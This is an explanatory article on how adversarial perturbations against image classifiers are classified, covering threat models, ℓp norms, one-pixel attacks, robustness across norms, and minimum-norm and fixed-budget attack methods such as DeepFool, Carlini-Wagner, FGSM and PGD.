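# How adversarial perturbations are classified: scope, visibility, limitation and measurement

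## What is an adversarial perturbation, and along which dimensions is it classified?

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that makes a machine-learning model get that input wrong. Most of the research concerns photographs. An attacker changes the pixel values slightly, and the model labels the altered picture differently even though a person sees no difference. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. The definition has hardly changed in a decade. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input that results from a small, well-crafted change to a real one. Some attacks don't fit this description well, such as a printed sticker that anyone can see. Surveys therefore classify perturbations by how many inputs one perturbation works on, whether people notice it,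 how the attack keeps it small, and how its size is computed.

### Classifier, loss and gradient

Take a classifier that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled pictures. Its input x is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Its output is a probability for every category, and the predicted label is the category with the highest one:

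C(x) = arg maxₖ p(k | x)

Training requires a number for how wrong the classifier is on a picture whose true label is y. This number is the loss. A common choice is cross-entropy, which for a single picture comes to

J(x, y) = −log p(y | x)

A classifier that gives the true label a probability of 0.99 has a loss of about 0.01, and one that gives it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. Training lowers the average loss by adjusting the model's internal parameters. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the picture, and for that it helps to know how the loss responds to each pixel value. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is the list of those responses:

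∇ₓJ(x, y) = (∂J/∂x₁, …, ∂J/∂xₙ)

A positive entry means that raising the corresponding value raises the loss, and a negative entry means that lowering it does. Backpropagation, the algorithm already used in training, needs little computation to produce the whole list. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used this to build a fast attack.

Goodfellow and colleagues also used a linear model to explain why tiny changes can be enough. Such a model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If every value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight. No value moves by more than ε, but the total effect grows with n, which is 150,528 for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Random noise of the same size mostly fails to do this,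 because its positive and negative effects on the sum cancel on average. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way. That remains one hypothesis among several, and Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, found no fully accepted explanation in the literature they surveyed.

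### The perturbation and its discovery

With these pieces the definition is short. An adversarial perturbation δ is the difference between an original input x and an altered input x' that changes the prediction:

x' = x + δ, with C(x') ≠ C(x)

Machado and colleagues use this form. If the space of all possible images is divided into regions, one for each label, δ is an arrow that carries x over a border. Other papers compare the new prediction with the true label y instead, and require C(x') ≠ y. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, note that usage varies and that many papers also require the classifier to have labeled the original x correctly. The two definitions agree on images the classifier gets right but differ on images it already gets wrong, which affects how many attacks count as successful.

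Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported the effect for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They picked a wrong label t and looked for the smallest δ for which C(x + δ) = t, with all pixel values still in the valid range. Solving this exactly is too hard, so they used a general-purpose optimisation routine to minimise a weighted sum of the size of δ and the loss for the label t. In one set of examples, the network classified every altered picture as "ostrich". On ImageNet, the altered pictures looked the same as the originals to the human eye. Many also fooled networks that had a different architecture or were trained on different pictures.

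Attacks on classifiers predate the work of Szegedy and colleagues. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy for the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) cite work from 2004 on getting spam past linear filters, and they credit Battista Biggio and colleagues with independently finding a gradient-based attack in 2013. The work of Szegedy and colleagues was surprising because it showed that the best image classifiers of the day failed on changes nobody could see.

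### What the attacker wants, knows and may do

An attacker with no restrictions could replace a photograph of a panda with one of a gibbon, and the label "gibbon" would then be correct. Results about adversarial perturbations therefore need a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to change.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the standard formulas for classifying attacks by goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier assigns any wrong label, C(x') ≠ y. A targeted attack succeeds only if C(x') = t, where t is a label the attacker chose beforehand. With 1,000 categories, an untargeted attack has 999 acceptable outcomes and a targeted attack has one. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, accordingly call untargeted attacks easier. With two categories, there is only one wrong label, so the distinction disappears.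 The direction of the error can still matter. For example, a malware author wants a malicious program to pass as harmless and has little use for the reverse.

Attacks are also classified by how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its architecture and parameters, and can compute the gradient directly. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and read the answers, but can still estimate the gradient from many queries, or build the perturbation on a different model and hope that it also works on the target. Vassilev and colleagues add a grey-box range between the two, which includes, for instance, an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters. Carlini and colleagues advise testing defences against white-box attackers, because a model that withstands them will also withstand black-box attackers, while the converse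 does not hold.

What the attacker may change is usually a matter of size. The threat model names a distance D and a budget ε, and only inputs with D(x, x') ≤ ε count. This makes it possible to define robust accuracy:

robust accuracy = share of test pairs (x, y) with C(x') = y for every x' such that D(x, x') ≤ ε

The "for every" condition is hard to verify in practice. Checking every x' within the budget is normally intractable, as Carlini and colleagues stress, so researchers run the attacks they have and count the inputs that are still classified correctly. A published robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack can lower. In one experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, a network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits at a budget of 0.25, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). After they added such digits to the training data, the error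 rate fell to 17.9%. The corresponding accuracy of 82.1% measures resistance to one quick, single-step attack, not to every perturbation within the budget.

The fooling rate is a different count. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, define it as the share of inputs whose predicted label changes:

fooling rate = share of inputs x with C(x + δ) ≠ C(x)

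The fooling rate ignores the true label, so a picture that δ moves from a wrong label to the right one counts as fooled. With no perturbation, a classifier that is right about 75% of its test pictures has a fooling rate of zero and a robust accuracy of 75%, so the two need not add up to 100%. Differences in the threat model also make comparison harder. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems that act in the physical world, warns against any comparison of success rates across threat models or objectives.

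### The four dimensions

The dimensions come from two surveys. Yuan and colleagues sort perturbations by scope, limitation and measurement, and Machado and colleagues sort them by scope, visibility and measurement.

Scope is the set of inputs on which the attacker intends a single perturbation to work. For the photograph classifier, an individual perturbation is designed for one photograph, while a universal perturbation causes errors on most photographs it is added to.

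Visibility is whether and how a person can notice the perturbation. The altered photograph may look identical to the original, or it may contain an obvious foreign object.

Limitation is how an attack keeps the perturbation small. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest δ that changes the photograph's label, and a fixed-budget attack searches for the most damaging δ of size at most ε.

Measurement is the formula for the size of δ. For a photograph, the size could be the number of changed values, the largest change to any one value, or something closer to human judgement.

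Two well-known attacks sit far apart on all of these. The first is the faint pattern that Goodfellow and colleagues computed for a photograph of a panda, using the network GoogLeNet. They took the gradient of the loss, kept only the sign of each entry, and multiplied by the budget:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Every value in the picture moves up or down by the same amount, an ε of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the altered picture a gibbon.

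The second is a sticker that Brown, Mané and colleagues made for *Adversarial Patch* (2017). They pasted a patch into many training pictures at random positions, sizes and angles, adjusted the patch's pixels by gradient descent until networks labelled the pictures "toaster" wherever it appeared, and then printed it. The network VGG16 labelled a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook on it "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker on the table, the label was "toaster" with 99% confidence.

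| Dimension | Faint pattern on the panda | Printed toaster patch |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One photograph | Any scene that contains the patch |
| Visibility | Imperceptible | In plain view |
| Limitation | Every change capped at ε = 0.007 | No cap on pixel changes inside the patch; the experimenters set its area |
| Measurement | Largest change to a single value | Share of the picture that the patch covers |

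The patch fits the definitions less neatly than the table suggests. It replaces pixels instead of adding to them, so the difference δ = x' − x varies with the scene underneath. Only the patch stays fixed, so "universal" has to refer to the patch. Its visibility is also hard to classify. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of attacks and defences, calls it visible but arguably inconspicuous, and Brown and colleagues suggest that people who notice it may take it for a piece of art. They also made a disguised version by keeping the patch close to a tie-dye pattern. That attack minimises the distance between the patch and the tie-dye pattern rather than any distance from the original photograph.

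A single scale, running from small, hidden and made for one picture to large, obvious and general, cannot classify every attack. The patch and the pattern on the panda are weak evidence for four separate dimensions because they differ on all of them, but other attacks differ on only some. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a single δ that changed GoogLeNet's label on 78.9% of the validation pictures, with no value moving by more than 10 on a scale of roughly 250. They describe it as "quasi-imperceptible", so it has the same scope as the patch and the same visibility as the pattern on the panda. When they capped the straight-line distance instead of the largest single change, another universal perturbation reached 82.0%. The two runs differed only in the measurement and the corresponding budget.

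Perturbations with the same kind of limitation can also differ in visibility. Goodfellow and colleagues applied the formula behind the panda pattern to handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, a quarter of the way from black to white. People can still read those digits, but the change is hard to miss. Both perturbations are limited by a cap and measured in the same way. Visibility still depends partly on the limitation, because a cap below what a screen can display guarantees that nobody sees the perturbation.

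### Properties of the attacker

Surveys list the attacker's knowledge and goal alongside these dimensions, but both describe the attacker rather than the perturbation. The attacker's knowledge can change while the perturbation's entries in the table stay the same. Brown and colleagues trained one patch on five networks and tested it on the same five, which is a white-box attack. They trained another on four networks and tested it on a fifth, which is a black-box attack. Both patches belong in the same column of the table. An attacker with less knowledge may still need a larger perturbation. On a phone app that they had not trained against, the printed patch had some effect only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture, though they had not optimised it for printing either.

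The attacker's goal can also change while the scope, cap and measurement stay the same. To make the panda attack targeted, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the desired label t and steps against it, so that δ = −ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, t)). Yuan and colleagues list this variant among the extensions of the original method. The new δ is still made for one photograph, and its size is capped and measured as before.

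The budget, or limit on size, is harder to assign, because Yuan and colleagues treat it as a property of the perturbation, whereas Carlini and colleagues treat it as one of the attacker's capabilities. Both readings are reasonable, because a defence's designers state their claim in terms of a measurement and a budget. If they claim resistance to perturbations with a straight-line size of up to 1.5, an attack that keeps each individual change below 0.1 but has a straight-line size above 1.5 does not refute the claim, though it is still useful to know about. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, with no separate axis for the perturbation. Scope appears there mainly in the glossary entry for "functional attack", an attack optimised over a set of data instead of a single data point.

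## How do ℓp norms measure the size of a perturbation?

For images, the formula for the size of a perturbation is usually an ℓp norm, which Silva and Najafirad (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*, call the most commonly used measure. For a perturbation δ made up of n values, the general formula is

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Four versions matter in practice:

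- ℓ0: ‖δ‖₀ = the number of values with δᵢ ≠ 0
- ℓ1: ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + … + |δₙ|
- ℓ2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²)
- ℓ∞: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

The general formula gives ℓ1 and ℓ2 directly. As p grows, the largest change dominates the sum, and the result approaches ℓ∞. ℓ0, the number of nonzero changes, is defined by convention because 1/p is undefined at p = 0. It isn't strictly a norm, because doubling every change would double a norm but doesn't affect this count.

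A cap on ℓ0 limits how many values an attacker can change, but not how far. A cap on ℓ∞ limits how far each value can change, but as Machado and colleagues point out, it lets an attacker change every pixel. A cap on ℓ1 limits the total change, which the attacker can concentrate in a few values or spread over many. ℓ2 also allows both, but squaring gives large individual changes more weight. Changing one value by 0.1 produces the same ℓ2 norm as changing a hundred values by 0.01 each, but the same ℓ1 norm as changing only ten values by 0.01 each.

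Take a picture with just four values, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and three ways to change it:

| δ | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.03, 0, −0.03, 0) | 2 | 0.06 | ≈ 0.042 | 0.03 |
| (0.03, 0.03, −0.03, 0.03) | 4 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| (0.06, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Whether one perturbation is smaller than another depends on the norm. Changing all four values instead of two leaves ℓ∞ at 0.03 but raises ℓ2 to 0.06. Putting the whole change into one value gives the smallest ℓ0 in the table and the largest ℓ∞.

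The norm also affects what an attack looks like. Suppose the loss responds linearly to small changes, with gradient g. The most damaging perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget moves every value by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, as in the panda pattern from the previous section. Within an ℓ2 budget, the perturbation is proportional to g, so more sensitive values move further. Within an ℓ1 budget, it changes only the value with the largest gradient until that value reaches black or white, then moves on to the value with the next largest. ℓ∞ attacks therefore tend to produce a faint texture over the whole picture, while ℓ1 and ℓ0 attacks tend to produce specks.

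Yuan and colleagues sorted the attack papers in their survey by norm, counting some papers under several norms. Eleven used ℓ2, five ℓ∞, two ℓ0 and one ℓ1.

### Why published sizes are hard to compare

The most common source of confusion is the pixel scale. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, while most networks use fractions from 0 to 1. Both scales appear in the formulas that Yuan and colleagues collected, where one formula keeps the altered picture between 0 and 1 and another caps values at 255. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, give an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 on the 0–1 scale. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, write their budgets as fractions, 4/255 for ℓ∞ and 2000/255 for ℓ1. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation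 Ratio* (2025) lists ε·255, which gives budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 12. Converting from the 0–255 scale to the 0–1 scale divides ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ by 255 and leaves ℓ0 unchanged.

Some networks use yet another input range. On a 0–1 scale, the smallest step in an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004. Goodfellow and colleagues equated their ε of 0.007 with the smallest 8-bit step, which is correct only if the network's inputs span roughly two units, as on a scale from −1 to 1.

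An ℓ0 value depends on whether it counts pixels or colour values. Changing one colour pixel gives an ℓ0 of 1 in the first case and up to 3 in the second. Yuan and colleagues define ℓ0 as a number of pixels, but report the result of one attack as a share of "input features" (4.02%). The two counts agree for greyscale digits but can differ by a factor of three for colour photographs.

Norms can also be absolute or relative. A relative ℓ2 norm divides the norm of the perturbation by the norm of the picture, ‖δ‖₂ / ‖x‖₂. If every value in a picture is 0.5, a change of 8/255 to each value has a relative size of about 6% at any resolution. The same change to a darker picture has the same absolute size but a larger relative size.

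### The effect of dimension

Absolute norms depend heavily on how many values a picture has. For any perturbation of n values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞

The left inequality becomes an equality when only one value changes, and the right one when all values change by the same amount. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, whose square root is about 55.4, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 permits an ℓ2 size of up to 1.74. A 224-by-224 picture has 150,528 values, so an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 permits an ℓ2 size of up to about 6.1, which is 3.5 times as large even though the cap on each value is half as high. An ℓ2 budget is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the picture.

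ℓ1 grows faster still, because its upper limit is n times the ℓ∞ size. An ℓ1 budget of 12 is common for pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. Spread evenly, it moves each value by about 1/255, the smallest step a file can record. Concentrated, it takes twelve values all the way from black to white, which is enough to turn four black pixels white.

Maini and colleagues use a related comparison to explain why they train their networks to resist ℓ1 perturbations instead of ℓ0 ones, although they also test the networks with ℓ0 attacks. On a 0–1 scale no value can change by more than 1, so a perturbation that changes k values has an ℓ1 size of at most k. An attacker with an ℓ1 budget of k can therefore do everything that an attacker with an ℓ0 budget of k can do, and more. This is only true if ℓ0 counts colour values instead of pixels, because changing one colour pixel can produce an ℓ1 size of 3.

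### One pixel

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, took the ℓ0 budget to its extreme. Their attack may change a single pixel, but may give it any colour:

maximise p(t | x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖₀ ≤ 1

Here ℓ0 counts pixels and t is the wrong label that the attacker wants. The attack uses only the probabilities the network returns, not its gradients, and searches with differential evolution. Each candidate perturbation consists of five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. The search starts with 400 random candidates. In every generation it forms 400 new ones by combining randomly chosen existing ones, and each new candidate replaces its parent if it gives t a higher probability. The search runs for at most 100 generations.

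Su and colleagues tested the one-pixel attack on three networks, using 500 pictures per network from a Kaggle version of CIFAR-10, which contains 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes. They ran the attack on each picture once for each of the nine wrong labels. It produced the chosen label in 17% to 23% of attempts, and at least one wrong label for 68.71%, 72.85% and 63.53% of the pictures on the three networks. Changing three pixels instead of one raised the last of these measures on the first network from 68.71% to 86.53%.

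The Kaggle pictures inflate these rates. Some were blurred, rotated or contained bad pixels before the attack, and the experiment included pictures that the networks already misclassified. On the original CIFAR-10 test set, using only pictures that the networks classified correctly, the rates were 22.60%, 35.20% and 31.40%. Su and colleagues conclude that one pixel is enough for most natural images, which holds for the Kaggle set but not for the original test set. On 150 ImageNet pictures of 227 by 227 pixels, the rate against the older network AlexNet was 16.04%. Two surveys, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) and one by Yuan and colleagues, quote an outdated success rate of 70.97% and average confidence of 97.47%. The later version of Su and colleagues' paper gives 68.36% and 73.22%.

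The attack sometimes worked without the evolutionary search. When Su and colleagues repainted random pixels in random colours, they fooled two of the networks on 49.70% and 41.72% of the Kaggle pictures. They fooled the third network, VGG16, on only 15.57%, compared with 63.53% using the evolutionary search. Vulnerable pixels seem to be common in some pictures and rare in others. Among the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit, *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) found one vulnerable pixel in a picture of the digit 2 and 47 in a picture of the digit 7. It also found pairs of pixels that changed the label only when altered together.

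A one-pixel perturbation can be small under one norm and large under another. On the first of the three networks, successful attacks changed each colour value of the pixel by an average of 123 on the 0–255 scale, or 0.48 on the 0–1 scale. If all three colour values change by that much, the perturbation has an ℓ1 size of about 1.4, an ℓ2 size of about 0.84 and an ℓ∞ size of about 0.48. It is well within an ℓ1 budget of 12, but it exceeds an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and is about fifteen times an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

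Su and colleagues also took their result as evidence against Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that many small changes add up. It does show that accumulation isn't the only way to change a label. But the single change is about half the full range, so the attack does little to explain why changes too small to see are enough to change a label. Researchers have since applied the attack in other fields, and *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) lists studies on digital pathology and facial expression recognition.

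### Does robustness in one norm carry over to another?

*Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) argues that a network vulnerable to the usual attacks may resist one-pixel attacks, and vice versa. For any pair of norms, the question is whether robustness under one carries over to the other. This matters for the usual defence, adversarial training, because it adds attacked pictures to the training data, and those attacks are made under a chosen norm. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) says that networks trained this way typically overfit to the type of perturbation used in training.

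Tramèr and Boneh proved that in one simple task this is unavoidable. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature x₀ equals y most of the time, and d weak features each have an average of ηy, with random noise of standard deviation 1. If d is 10,000 and η is 0.02, the sum of the weak features averages 200y with a standard deviation of 100, so a classifier that uses the sign of this sum is right about 98% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.04 can shift the average of every weak feature from 0.02y to −0.02y, which reverses the average sum. An attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 2 can shift the sum by only 2. But if a classifier uses only x₀, the ℓ1 attacker can flip it by using the whole budget on that feature, while the ℓ∞ attacker can change x₀ by only 0.04, too little to turn +1 into −1.

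No classifier can do well against both attacks. The ℓ∞ attacker can take an input labeled +1 and make its weak features look like those of a −1 input. The ℓ1 attacker can take an input labeled −1 and flip its strong feature. The resulting inputs have exactly the same distribution, so a classifier that gets more of one group right gets more of the other wrong. Its error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 50%, which is no better than always answering +1. Tramèr and Boneh caution that this task is far simpler than real data, so the theorem doesn't show that the same tradeoff is unavoidable for photographs.

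In their experiments on CIFAR-10, the conflict was milder. Networks trained against a single norm reached a robust accuracy of 71.0% for ℓ∞ (budget 4/255) and 66.2% for ℓ1 (budget 2000/255). If the attacker may choose the norm for each picture, a single network that matched both would classify at most 66.2% of pictures correctly. Against this attacker, a network trained on whichever attack did more damage to each picture reached 61.1%, and the network trained only against ℓ∞ reached 16.4%.

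The conflict was worse on handwritten digits, partly because of the norms themselves. Most pixels in these images are black. A network can resist ℓ∞ attacks by ignoring pixel values below the attack budget, because these attacks can't raise a black pixel above it. ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks can raise a few pixels above that threshold, but the gradient below it is zero, so gradient-based attacks have no direction to follow. The network then appears robust in all three norms when it isn't. Gradient-free attacks reduced the accuracy of a network trained against attacks in all three norms to about 50%.

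Maini and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks against all three norms. The columns give robust accuracy within each budget, and the last one counts only pictures that survive every attack:

| Norms used in training | ℓ∞ (0.03) | ℓ2 (0.5) | ℓ1 (12) | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| ℓ1 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| All three, with multi steepest descent | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

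Robustness sometimes carries over between norms. At these budgets, training against ℓ∞ protects almost as well against ℓ2 as training against ℓ2 does, but it protects poorly against ℓ1. The ℓ1 row looks odd because the network trained against ℓ1 fails even in that norm. It did reasonably well against the kind of ℓ1 attack used in its training but failed against attacks that don't use gradients. Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ1 network did much better with a different ℓ1 training attack and a smaller budget, so the row probably reflects the training attack as much as the norm.

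The method in the last row, multi steepest descent, builds one perturbation in small steps. At each step it tries a move for every norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most. Two simpler ways of combining the three attacks did as follows: training on the worst of them reached 34.9%, and training on all of them reached 40.6%. The network in the last row is also more accurate than the ℓ2-trained network under ℓ2 attacks, so training against several norms doesn't always reduce accuracy against each one.

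Progress since then has been slow. In *S2O*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) claim state-of-the-art results for the same type of network on CIFAR-10. They added a penalty on correlations between the network's weights to *RAMP* (2024), a method for training against several norms. With budgets of 2/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1, the network classified 59.9% of pictures correctly under all three attacks, compared with 59.1% without the penalty. With budgets of 8/255, 1.5 and 12, it classified 37.5% correctly, compared with 37.1%. Gains this small could come from random variation between training runs. In the same comparison, the 2019 method of Tramèr and Boneh reaches 56.4% and 35.6%, so accuracy has risen by only about 3.5 and 2 points in seven years. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) also found lower robust accuracy under attacks that span ℓ1,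 ℓ2 and ℓ∞ in a newer architecture.

Maini and colleagues used an ℓ∞ budget almost four times as large as that of Jin and colleagues, so the 13-point difference between their results (47.0% and 59.9%) should not be read as an advance. The norm against which a model is least robust also depends on the budgets. In the results of Jin and colleagues, it is ℓ1 for the smaller set of budgets (59.9%, against 73.6% for ℓ∞) and ℓ2 for the larger set (37.6%, against 52.6% for ℓ1).

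In most of this work, "union" means the share of pictures that survive every attack, which can't exceed the lowest result for any single norm. *Generalist++* (2025) uses it for the average of the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 results. By that definition, the network trained with multi steepest descent would score 56%, although at most 48% of pictures survive both attacks.

Even the stricter definition leaves out an attacker who mixes types of perturbation within one image. Tramèr and Boneh proved that splitting a budget between two ℓp norms doesn't help the attacker against linear classifiers, but on their CIFAR-10 network it lowered accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixing ℓ∞ noise with small rotations and shifts, which ℓp norms don't describe well, lowered another network's accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%.

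## Is the perturbation made as small as possible, or kept within a limit?

An attacker who has chosen a norm can use it in two ways. A minimum-norm attack minimises the norm and treats the error as a condition:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ subject to C(x + δ) ≠ y

A fixed-budget attack caps the norm and maximises the loss:

maximise J(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

In both problems, x + δ must also stay within the valid pixel range, here 0 to 1. Yuan and colleagues call the minimized perturbations "optimized" and the limited ones "constraint" perturbations. A minimum-norm attack returns a perturbation size for each picture, while a fixed-budget attack only shows whether it could change the label within ε.

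*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) treats the two problems as versions of one problem with two conflicting aims, a confident error and a small perturbation. A minimum-norm attack sacrifices confidence to minimize the perturbation, so the altered input ends up barely past the border between two labels. A fixed-budget attack accepts a larger perturbation for a more confident error, and usually moves the input as far past the border as the budget allows.

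### A linear classifier

For a linear classifier, both problems have exact solutions. Take one with two labels and an input of three values. Its score is f(x) = w·x + b with weights w = (2, −1, 2), and the sign of the score decides the label. Suppose the score of some input is 0.09. A perturbation changes it by 2δ₁ − δ₂ + 2δ₃, so the attacker has to bring that sum down to −0.09, plus a hair more to get past zero. The cheapest way to do this depends on the norm:

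| Norm | Smallest perturbation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | (−0.02, 0.01, −0.02) | 0.03 |
| ℓ∞ | (−0.018, 0.018, −0.018) | 0.018 |
| ℓ1 | (−0.045, 0, 0) | 0.045 |

The sizes depend on how far a perturbation of size ε can move the score. The previous section gave the most damaging perturbation for each norm. Here it shifts the score by (2 + 1 + 2)ε = 5ε under ℓ∞, 2ε under ℓ1 and 3ε under ℓ2. The factors 5, 2 and 3 are themselves norms of w, namely its ℓ1, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. The general rule is

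largest |w·δ| with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε is ε·‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The norm with index q is the dual norm of the one with index p. ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are dual to each other, and ℓ2 is dual to itself. Dividing the score by the dual norm of the weights gives the minimum size:

minimum size = |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q

This yields 0.09/3 = 0.03, 0.09/5 = 0.018 and 0.09/2 = 0.045.

The same rule solves the fixed-budget problem. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.02 can lower the score by 0.10, from 0.09 to −0.01, so the attack succeeds. A budget of 0.015 can lower it by only 0.075, to 0.015, so no attack within that budget can change the label. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that many tiny changes add up is a special case of this rule, because their total of ε·m·n is ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights.

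The rule does not account for the pixel range. If the first value of the input is 0.01, it can fall by only 0.01, and the other two values must change more to compensate. The minimum ℓ∞ size then rises from 0.018 to about 0.023, so a budget of 0.02 is no longer enough.

### Searching for the smallest perturbation

The borders between a deep network's labels are curved, so no formula gives the minimum size and attacks have to search for it. In the L-BFGS attack, named after its optimisation routine, Szegedy and colleagues minimised the weighted sum mentioned earlier, for a chosen wrong label t:

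minimise c·‖δ‖ + J(x + δ, t)

The constant c determines how heavily the objective penalises a larger perturbation. If c is too high, δ stays close to zero and the label doesn't change. If c is too low, the label changes, but δ is larger than it needs to be. The attacker therefore solves the problem for different values of c and keeps the smallest δ that produces t. Each value requires a full optimisation, and Yuan and colleagues call the procedure time-consuming and impractical.

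DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, applies the linear formula repeatedly. With two labels and a score f, it works as follows:

1. Compute the score and its gradient at the current picture xᵢ.
2. Pretend that f is linear and take the smallest ℓ2 step that would bring it to zero, which is −f(xᵢ)·∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂².
3. Add the step to the picture, and repeat until the label changes.

On the linear classifier above, a single step of (−0.02, 0.01, −0.02) reaches the border. A curved score takes more steps. Suppose an input has one value, x = 1, and the score is x² − 0.25, so the border lies at 0.5. DeepFool moves from 1 to 0.625, then to about 0.513, then to about 0.500. It gets closer to the border without crossing it, so it needs a small extra push to cross. With more than two labels, DeepFool estimates the distance to the border of every other label and steps towards the nearest.

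DeepFool is fast because it never revisits a step. As a result, the border point it reaches may not be the closest one to the original picture, so the perturbation size it returns is an upper bound on the true minimum.

Carlini and Wagner designed a slower and more careful attack to defeat defensive distillation, a defence that trains a network on the output probabilities of another. They replaced the cross-entropy loss with a function g:

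minimise ‖δ‖ₚ + c·g(x + δ), where g(x') = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x') − Zₜ(x'), −κ)

Zᵢ is the logit for label i, the raw score that the network later converts to a probability. (Yuan and colleagues describe Z as the probabilities, but Cinà and colleagues list this loss as a difference of logits.) If t has a logit of 3 and the highest-scoring other label has 5, then g is 2. Once t leads by κ, g stops falling, and the optimiser can only improve the total by shrinking δ. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0, so any lead is enough. Cross-entropy, by contrast, keeps falling as the network's confidence in t rises, so part of the L-BFGS attack's perturbation goes to raising confidence more than the attack needs.

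They also wrote each value of the altered picture as ½(tanh(u) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 whatever u is. This removes the range condition, so ordinary training algorithms such as Adam can do the optimisation. Here c multiplies the error term instead of the size, so the attacker uses a binary search with 20 rounds to look for the smallest c that works.

The attack described above is the ℓ2 version. The ℓ0 distance has no useful gradient, so the ℓ0 version runs the ℓ2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixels that contribute least, until changing the remaining pixels no longer produces an adversarial example. Minimising the ℓ∞ distance directly also works badly, because the distance depends only on the largest change at each step. The ℓ∞ version penalises every change above a threshold τ, and lowers τ by a tenth whenever all changes are below it.

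### Staying within a budget

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the single step that Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda. Applied to the linear classifier with ε = 0.02, it gives (−0.02, 0.02, −0.02), which is the exact solution. On a deep network, the gradient at x is a reliable guide only close to x, so a full step of ε may miss the region of the nearest wrong label or pass all the way through it.

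Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. For an ℓ∞ budget:

1. Start at x, or at a random point within the budget.
2. Move every value by a small amount α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
3. Project back into the budget by cutting any change larger than ε back to ε, and clip the picture to the valid range.
4. Repeat a fixed number of times.

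With ε = 0.02 and α = 0.008, three steps in the same direction would change a value by 0.024, but the projection limits the change to 0.02. For an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, and if δ is longer than ε, the projection multiplies it by ε/‖δ‖₂. Yuan and colleagues describe an earlier version by Kurakin and colleagues, the basic iterative method (BIM), which always starts at x. A random start helps when the gradient at x is misleading, and an attacker can repeat the run from several starting points.

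PGD doesn't minimize the perturbation within its limit. If it changes a picture's label with a limit of 8/255, the smallest perturbation that would change that label is at most 8/255, but it could be 1/255.

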